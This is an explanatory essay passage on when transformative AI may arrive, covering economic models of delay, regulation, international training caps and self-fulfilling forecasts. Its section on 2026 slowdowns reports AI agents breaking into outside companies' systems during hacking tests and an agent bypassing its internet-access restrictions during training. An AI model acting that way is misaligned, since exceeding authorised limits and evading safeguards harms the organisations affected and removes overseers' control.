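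In the toy model, governments cut the arrival probability by 0.8% whenever people's believed probability rose by 1%. If they instead raised the arrival probability by 0.2%, the policy brake would be −0.2 and the feedback strength would be 0.5. The toy model's breakthrough would then raise the arrival probability from 5% to 6.05%, for an average wait of 16.5 years, compared with 18.8 years when governments brake. We can't determine from theory alone whether governments will raise or lower the probability. The same government may do both, for example by paying for chip factories while restricting what companies do with the chips.

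### Delaying invention and delaying use

A limit on the size of training runs delays the invention of more capable AI, while a rule that keeps AI out of courtrooms delays only its use. The difference affects the date of transformative AI because AI can meet Karnofsky's definition through its capabilities alone, whereas Maresca's is met only when enough companies use AI to make growth jump.

A rule on the use of AI also affects invention, because customers' payments help to buy the next generation of chips. The effect of withholding a finished model is less clear, because the company loses revenue but its researchers can still use the model, along with the chips that would have served customers.

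### Waiting to find out what goes wrong

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Every industry in the model begins with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a "disaster", in which it starts to do serious harm wherever people use it. Only some industries can then switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models even after finding that pupils learn less with them.

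Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one lowers the estimated chance. In the main example, that chance starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance has dropped to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. A planner who wants the best outcome for society therefore starts with the industries where the damage would be smallest and adds riskier ones as confidence grows.

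The example assumes that a disaster would do between one and five times as much damage as an industry's output, and that each industry has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. With those numbers, the formula gives these dates for the planner's choices:

| Growth rate of new technology | First industry switches | Half have switched | All have switched |
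|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

The faster technology gets its first users sooner but takes longer to reach everyone. Its harm grows with its abilities, so a late disaster would be much worse than an early one. Its benefits also grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, so most of their value lies in the distant future and a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little of it. In the journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state this result only for cases where the damage is large.

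Companies switch too early because they bear only part of the harm. They may also switch in the wrong order, since a social media platform could profit from spreading disinformation that badly damages democracy. A separate tax for each industry could fix both problems, but the government would need to know how much harm each one would do. A single tax can fix them only if the industries that would harm society most also expect the most harm to themselves. For other cases, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which bans the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and allows it in the rest.

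The planner in this model chooses when each industry switches to the technology, and the companies' own choices form an equilibrium, but the model takes the technology's arrival and rate of improvement as given. The decisive assumption is that people learn about the danger as time passes, at the same speed no matter how widely the technology is used. If they could learn only from use, slower adoption would also slow the learning. Acemoglu and Lensman say this needs more work.

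The fixed rate of improvement is at least as big a problem for AI. A technology with no users for 18 years would have no revenue to pay for research, so a rule this strict about use would probably also delay invention.

### Safety as something richer societies buy

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who worry about human extinction should usually want technology in general to advance faster. In their simulation, society can consume everything it produces or give some of it up for safety, either by paying for precautions or by banning risky ways of producing things. If $A$ is the level of technology and $x$ is the share of potential consumption that people keep, then

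$$\text{consumption}=Ax,\qquad \text{annual risk}\propto Ax^2$$

If technology doubles and people keep their consumption the same, $x$ halves and so does the risk. But a poor society would rather consume the gains, so at first it spends nothing on safety and the risk rises with technology. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and their future becomes more valuable, so they start to pay for safety and the risk eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop.

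The simulation starts with today's risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden leap ten years ahead would skip ten years of that risk and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

The result holds only if $\eta$, which sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises, is above one. Otherwise people never give up enough consumption, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. GATE's value of 1.45 would meet this condition, but Maresca's value of 1 would not.

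The model takes the speed of technological progress as given. Its planner chooses only how much to spend on safety, and even a severe ban lowers consumption without slowing invention. The argument also concerns speeding up all technologies together, so little can be inferred from it about slowing AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that society might do better to advance vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens.

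TAI also fits the main model badly, because much of its danger may come from building it. If each new system carries a fixed risk no matter when it is built, going faster doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping would. In an extended model where risk comes from development, a speed-up can raise or lower the danger. In the newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may be high, given that some dangerous technologies already exist.

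According to a *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier draft made consumption the source of the risk, when new technology is a more plausible source. The 2024 model makes technology a source of risk, so I think his objection is now much weaker.

It still assumes a government that spends the right amount on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example without such a government, in which safety measures improve over time regardless of wealth. Faster technology can then turn an avoidable catastrophe into a certain one.

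### The best date for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that safety improves as time passes. He asks when people now alive would want someone to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, that a successful launch would cure ageing and give them about 1,400 years, and that a failed one would kill everybody. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of failure was below 97%.

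Waiting allows safety research to reduce that chance, but 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

where $m_0$ is the death rate before the launch, $m_1$ the death rate after a successful one and $r$ the rate at which research reduces the risk. The formula gives these waits:

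| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The formula gives short waits when research reduces the risk quickly, because the work is soon done, and often when research barely reduces it, because waiting achieves little. The risk can also still be high when the wait ends. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the formula's launch date comes when there is still a 19% chance of killing everyone.

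That recommendation depends on counting only people who are alive now and assuming they would have 1,400 years of life if all goes well. If success added just 20 years to their lives, the nine-year wait in the table would become more than 19 years. Bostrom acknowledges that counting future generations could justify a far longer delay, but he leaves that for later work. By his reasoning, the poor 75-year-old who might want a delay to protect her wages also has a strong reason to want an early launch, because she may not live to see a late one.

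In a more detailed version, Bostrom takes the date when AGI becomes possible as given and lets the planner choose only how long to pause before deploying it. Safety research goes fastest just after that date, when researchers can study the real system. The best pause is often a few months or a few years. When the planner can also change the date of AGI, bringing it forward is often best. In one case where AGI would have taken five years, the planner launches it after 1.3 years. So a planner who cares a lot about safety may still want to hurry towards AGI, provided it can pause before deployment.

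Nobody has that much control, as Bostrom says. His planner has no rivals or investors, so the launch date is a choice rather than an equilibrium. A real government that hurried towards AGI to pause later might be unable to pause.

He also considers a planner who can test the system. This planner launches early if the system keeps passing its tests and waits if it keeps failing, rather than setting a date in advance. The launch timing then depends on the test results, regardless of what anyone believed about the timeline.

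### What slowed AI in 2026

The slowdowns that AI companies announced in 2026 mostly followed incidents of this kind. During a test of hacking skills in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

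On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI gave no end date and would resume training only with better safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

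Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how far any of this moved the date of TAI. A two-week pause in part of one company's training can't delay that company by much more than two weeks, and it may not affect the date at all if a rival was going to reach TAI first. The open-ended pause could have a larger effect, while shelving a release mainly delays use.

These pauses could make the date later overall, unlike the toy model's policy brake, which can never fully offset a breakthrough. A company that stops because its AI model escaped a test could easily lose more time than the model's new abilities had saved.

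Other people did respond to the pace of progress. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which said governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two. He wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry, so his call was a response to what he expected to happen next.

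Support for a slowdown doesn't guarantee one. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but there was no discernible pause afterwards, according to Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*.

The American government's response was mixed at best. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Audits might delay some releases, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The same day, according to the Associated Press, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Fear of the technology was pushing policy toward regulation, while fear of losing to China was pushing against it.

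Governments also affect the date through policies they adopt for other reasons. Bostrom's examples are chip export controls, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers, all of which would probably slow AI somewhat. The pause in Texas on grid approvals for data centres is another example, though a company that can't connect there may be able to build elsewhere.

American export controls may affect who builds TAI more than when it is built. If chipmakers sell chips to American companies instead of Chinese ones, the world's total computing power stays the same. In the earlier example of two rivals, moving a fifth of one company's chips to the other changed the average wait for TAI by less than three weeks.

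### A ten-year delay on paper

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a much longer delay. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to hold it back until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the deal would be a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance slowly and share everything except their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, calls a joint regulatory regime the linchpin of the plan.

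The ten years are an assumption rather than an estimate of what such a deal would achieve. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario simply has the government do what its authors recommend. He also regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American rules should come first, because they may be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely.

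Even if everything went to plan, TAI might not arrive much later, because the plan delays superintelligence by ten years but lets the economic transformation go ahead. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by 80,000 Hours, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. AI would have met Maresca's threshold of 30% growth, and probably Karnofsky's definition too, long before 2040.

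### How long a limit would last

A company that pauses alone can wait only until a rival catches up if it wants to keep its lead. Bostrom estimates that whichever company is ahead now leads by a few months. A longer pause would require government action, and a global pause would require an international agreement.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would cap the number of operations anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips. The agreement would also restrict dangerous research, because better algorithms would make the cap less effective.

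GATE's formula, with the same growth rates as before, gives a rough estimate of how quickly this would happen. Suppose an agreement capped training runs at the size of the largest one at the start of 2027.

| Agreement | AI can do 30% of tasks |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2028 |
| Training runs frozen | Late 2034 |
| Training runs frozen and algorithms improve half as fast | 2042 |

The cap alone causes a delay of about six years, and restricting research as well brings the delay to about fourteen. These figures assume that everyone complies. They may understate the delay, because researchers would find it harder to improve algorithms without larger training runs to learn from. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can monitor research, so the research limits would probably fail first.

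### Stockpiles, relocation and a rush to finish

AI progress may catch up after a pause ends. Suppose a government bans larger training runs for two years, but a company's stock of chips keeps growing fourfold a year. When the ban ends, the company has 16 times as many chips and can go straight to training the model it would have trained by then without the ban. A milestone due one year into the ban arrives about a year late, while one due a year after the ban ends might hardly be late. Bostrom adds that such a jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, since people would not have had a chance to get used to the systems in between.

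This depends on companies continuing to buy chips that they can't use for larger training runs. They might do so if revenue from serving customers covered the cost. If they stopped buying, and a quarter of their stock wore out or became obsolete each year, they would have 56% of it left after two years. An agreement could also limit the stock of chips directly or lift the ban in stages. Stockpiled algorithms are harder to deal with. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on home computers.

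Relocation could undo much of the delay from a national ban. Suppose countries with three quarters of the world's AI compute ban AI development. In the toy model, with an elasticity of 0.4 and an initial arrival probability of 5% a year, the average wait rises from 20 years to about 35 if all of that compute stops, but only to about 24 if half of it moves abroad and the rest stops. Bostrom also worries that the work might move to less careful companies, less cooperative states or secret military programmes.

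The best reply is that large data centres are hard to hide and take years to build, so most of the compute couldn't move quickly. That gives governments some time to negotiate, but it doesn't help against a country that already has plenty of chips and refuses to join. Bostrom fears that tighter enforcement could lead towards a totalitarian world government, or that a ban nobody can escape might never end.

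Companies might also rush to finish before a rule takes effect. A developer that expects a limit in 2029 has a reason to do its largest training runs in 2028, especially if the rule will exempt existing models. The expected rule would then bring some progress forward, at least for a while, but it would discourage investments that take longer to complete. If a data centre takes two years to build and the limit takes effect in three, the company gets one year of unrestricted use, so it may rent more chips now and build less.

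A government could reduce the rush by applying the limit to both old and new models, or by bringing it into force on the day it is announced. But it can't do much to stop companies from rushing during the years of debate beforehand, when they can already see the rule coming. Even a failed campaign may speed up AI development because, as Bostrom points out, calls for a pause draw every government's attention to how important the technology is.

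## Forecasting a date that forecasts can affect

Governments that respond to the expected date of TAI get that date partly from published forecasts. Once officials or investors act on a forecast, it becomes one of the beliefs in the toy loop and can change when TAI arrives.

A self-fulfilling forecast becomes more accurate because people act on it. For example, a forecast of TAI in 2032 might persuade investors to build the data centres that make that date possible. The same forecast would be self-defeating, or less accurate because people act on it, if it alarmed governments into a pause that delayed TAI until 2035. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives an example from elections, where a prediction that one candidate will almost certainly win may keep her supporters at home and make the result closer.

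If people react to every forecast, it might seem that nobody can publish a correct one.

### A correct forecast despite the reaction

Two papers from 1954 showed that this isn't so, under certain conditions. Herbert Simon wrote about polls that influence elections. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a market whose suppliers respond to a published price forecast. They distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because nobody acts on it, from a public one. *Performative Prediction* (2023) writes the relationship between a public forecast and the outcome as

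$$y = R(\hat{y})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the forecast and $y$ is what happens once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if the two are equal.

Suppose everyone expects TAI in 25 years, so governments do nothing and TAI is on course to arrive in 11. A forecaster works this out privately. If she publishes her forecast, governments will slow AI down, and the earlier the date she gives, the more they will slow it. To use invented numbers, suppose TAI arrives in $y = 21 - 0.4\hat{y}$ years when everyone expects it in $\hat{y}$ years.

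| Published forecast | When TAI then arrives |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 11 years |
| 20 years | 13 years |
| 15 years | 15 years |
| 11 years | 16.6 years |

Her private prediction of 11 years becomes wrong as soon as she publishes it, but a forecast of 15 years would be correct even though everyone reacts to it.

Simon's argument also covers reactions that are too complicated to solve like this. If the forecaster says TAI will arrive today, it arrives in 21 years, so her forecast is too early. If she says 50 years, it arrives in one, so her forecast is too late. If the reaction is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, some forecast in between must be correct. Both 1954 papers used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also works when a forecast covers several quantities at once.

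### Where the result breaks down

The outcome also has to stay within fixed limits. If a government always delayed TAI until one year after the forecast date, its reaction would be continuous, but every forecast would be a year too early. This couldn't happen with Simon's vote shares, which lie between 0% and 100%. A forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing the probability that TAI arrives by a given year, which has the same limits.

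Even if a correct forecast exists, forecasters may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe her. In the example, if people move only halfway from their old expectation of 25 years to the published date, the correct forecast is about 13.3 years. If she publishes 15 years instead, TAI arrives in 13. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

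The forecaster might instead publish a date, watch how spending and policy change, and revise. Starting from 11 years, she would revise to 16.6, then 14.4, then 15.3, and eventually settle at 15. But if governments reacted three times as strongly, each revision would miss by more than the last. She also has to observe the reaction before TAI arrives.

A sudden reaction can also make every single-date forecast wrong. Suppose a government imposes a long pause if the forecast is 12 years or less, and TAI arrives in 20 years with the pause and 8 without it. A forecast of 12 years or less then leads to arrival in 20 years, while a longer one leads to arrival in 8. A probabilistic forecast might still be accurate if nobody knows the government's exact threshold. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 20 years, and the government compares it with the average of the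 forecast. A forecast that gives a 50% chance of 8 years and a 50% chance of 20 has an average of 14, which triggers the pause half the time and so matches the forecast probabilities.

Several forecasts can also be correct. In the earlier example with two self-confirming beliefs, a forecaster whom everyone trusts could announce either one and be right. Accuracy gives her no reason to prefer either, and her choice would in effect decide how much the world invests. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that only one forecast can be correct if any change in the forecast changes the outcome by a smaller amount. This condition is much like requiring the toy loop's feedback strength to be below one.

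Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits. Among trackers, a forecaster's main problem is being believed, because a forecast that people believe can come true even without a sound private prediction behind it. AI investors could be trackers, if they build because they expect their rivals to build, or hermits, if they spend less when the field is crowded, as firms do in Loury's model.

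### Scoring a forecast that changed the outcome

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name performative prediction, which comes from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. A statistical model's predictions change the data that people later use to judge the model. A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge him a higher interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. A prediction rule is "performatively stable" if it still fits the data best after people have reacted to it. Such a rule corresponds to a correct public forecast in the 1954 papers.

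This complicates forecasters' track records. In one of the models in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, the true probability drifts towards the published one:

$$\text{new probability}=\alpha\hat{p}+(1-\alpha)p$$

Here $p$ is the probability if nobody publishes anything, $\hat{p}$ is the forecast and $\alpha$ measures the forecaster's influence. Suppose the chance of TAI by some date is 20%, a forecaster says 60%, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The chance rises to 40%, so an error of 40 percentage points looks like an error of 20. An influential forecaster can therefore seem more accurate than an obscure one who made the same mistake.

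*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can agree exactly with the probabilities they bring about and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a forecaster might give each of ten AI companies a 10% chance of building TAI first, and investors might respond by funding them all equally. If each company then had a 10% chance, the forecast would be correct, but it would have helped erase the differences that a better forecaster could have used to pick the likely winner.

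### Do AI forecasts have this power?

The best historical precedent is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a steady pace. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts, the semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for technology roadmaps, so that companies and governments could plan together. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. But suppliers could infer from Moore's law roughly what they had to deliver in the next few years, which a chipmaker can't do from a forecast of TAI in 2032.

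Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described another route in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks* (2018), which separates the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of having one. If leaders describe AI as a contest that one country will win, other countries have reason to fear losing, and cooperation starts to look naive. Each side may then spend more and take fewer precautions, so the talk helps create the race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers and officials describe AI as a shared project instead. The mechanism is plausible and fits the models in which a state hurries because it overestimates its rival, but it requires someone with a budget to believe the talk and act on it.

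Two publications combine an early date with a story about a race. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the model of existential risk and growth, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

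Both changed what some powerful people were talking about. Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, which warns about racing. When Douthat asked about a pause, though, Vance was still thinking in terms of a race and worried that China might not pause too.

The evidence of an effect on spending is weaker. Aschenbrenner started an investment firm named after his essay, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion, so some investors evidently took his view seriously. But that sum is about 0.4% of what the five largest American spenders invested in 2025, and a fund that buys existing shares gives no money directly to the companies. Those five companies increased their capital expenditure by almost half between 2022 and 2024, and AI was improving quickly throughout, so spending would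 probably have kept rising without either publication. Nobody seems to have traced a particular data centre or law to either one.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reviewed its authors' own scenario, *AI 2027*, and gave two small reasons to doubt that the scenario was self-fulfilling. The scenario had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. Its largest numerical error was overestimating how prominent AI would become in a public opinion survey.

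AI companies' own forecasts probably matter more, because the people making them control budgets. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the most bullish forecasters, with dates like 2027 and 2028. If a company's leaders believe such a date, it partly reflects what they plan to do, and even a date they don't believe may help them raise money.

Even a persuasive outsider would have a limited effect if the feedback is as weak as in the toy loop. With that loop's elasticities and no government response, a publication that raised everyone's estimate of the probability of arrival by a tenth would shorten the average wait from 20 years to about 19.4.

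### Separate dates for separate paths

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that chance. It recommends asking how timelines would differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. Answering such a question takes a conditional forecast, which also avoids much of the problem of people reacting to the forecast, because the forecaster can say what would happen under a pause without knowing whether her forecast will cause one.

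The AI Futures Project adopted this practice in August 2026. Its forecasters admitted that they had not been clear about whether they were predicting actual dates or dates without any deliberate slowdown. Their supporting material implied the first, while some of them had been assuming the second. Their forecasts now hold only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder, the AI that can replace a leading company's programmers:

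| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo can therefore forecast 2027 and campaign for a slowdown without contradicting himself. According to Axios, his colleague Thomas Larsen wants development spread over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. *AI 2040* describes that slower path.

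Forecasts of what will actually happen, unlike the AI Futures Project's conditional forecast, have to allow for delay. At the end of 2025, a combination of forecasts from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030. If governments stopped AI development, those forecasters would be wrong, but the AI Futures Project's forecast would not be shown wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

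The condition "as fast as is technically feasible" still doesn't determine how much money is available. The AI Futures Model uses projections of compute, which depend on how much compute investors will fund. Halstead noted in August that the projections were from December and that he now expected more capital expenditure. A complete conditional forecast would include assumptions about spending over time as well as policy.

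### From two medians to one forecast

To estimate when the milestone will arrive across all paths, a forecaster needs a probability for each path and a full distribution of arrival dates on that path.

Halstead's August forecast can serve as the path without a slowdown, because he also gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The slowdown path, which has a median of January 2040, and the 25% chance that it happens are both invented here. The overall probability for each date is 75% of the first column plus 25% of the second.

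| By January | No slowdown | Slowdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 50% | 18% | 42% |
| 2030 | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 2035 | 80% | 36% | 69% |
| 2050 | 90% | 70% | 85% |

The overall median is January 2030. If the forecaster had averaged the two medians with the same weights, she would have got late 2031, which is wrong. A median is the date at which the probability reaches 50%, so she has to combine the probabilities first and then find the date at which the combined probability reaches 50%. The error would be much larger if the slowdown path had a median of 2140 but the same probabilities up to 2030. The overall median would still be January 2030, but the average of the medians would be late 2056.

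The 25% chance of a slowdown also depends on how people react to the forecast. If an alarming forecast raised that chance to 50%, the overall median would move to around 2032 or 2033. A forecaster who publishes the overall figure therefore needs to say whether her chance of a slowdown includes the effect of publishing the forecast. She should also publish the separate columns, so that readers who disagree with her about politics can use their own weights.

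### Reading a revised forecast

These pieces don't all change for the same reasons, so a revision is easier to interpret when the forecaster publishes them separately.

| News | Date without a slowdown | Date with a slowdown | Chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves faster than expected | Earlier | Probably earlier | May rise |
| Companies plan to spend more | Earlier | Depends on what the rules allow | Little direct effect |
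| Governments become more willing to act | Unchanged | Unchanged, if the rules are the same | Rises |

Someone who saw only that the overall median had moved from 2030 to 2033 might conclude that AI progress had stalled, even though the change was due entirely to political news.

A forecast may also move because the forecaster changed the model. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later than in the model behind *AI 2027*. It attributed the change mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence.

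In April 2026, the forecast dates moved earlier, this time mainly because of new evidence about the technology. Kokotajlo (2026) cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, citing METR's updated measurements and results for new models. He also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him so much. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

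The August revision mostly came from new methods. The simplest starts with how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier, partly because the full AI Futures Model lets AI accelerate its own development.

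By November, the evidence had changed again. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of such a speedup by then had been less than 4%. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Kokotajlo had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

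Forecasters sometimes revise their dates in response to old evidence rather than a recent change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November revisions but thought that many people were catching up with evidence they should have acted on months earlier. He put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If he is right about the delay, several forecasters revising at once is weaker evidence of a recent change than it looks, especially if they are all responding to the same report.

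The November forecast came with a call for an industry-wide pause. If a pause happened and the AI arrived in 2035, the forecast would not be wrong, because its condition would not have been met. Partial slowdowns are harder to judge. OpenAI had already stopped some of its most advanced training in September, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as "substantial". If the AI arrives in 2029 after several such pauses, the forecasters could answer critics of their model by blaming the pauses. The forecasters could settle much of that argument in advance by stating how large and how long a cut in training or research compute would have to be to void the forecast.
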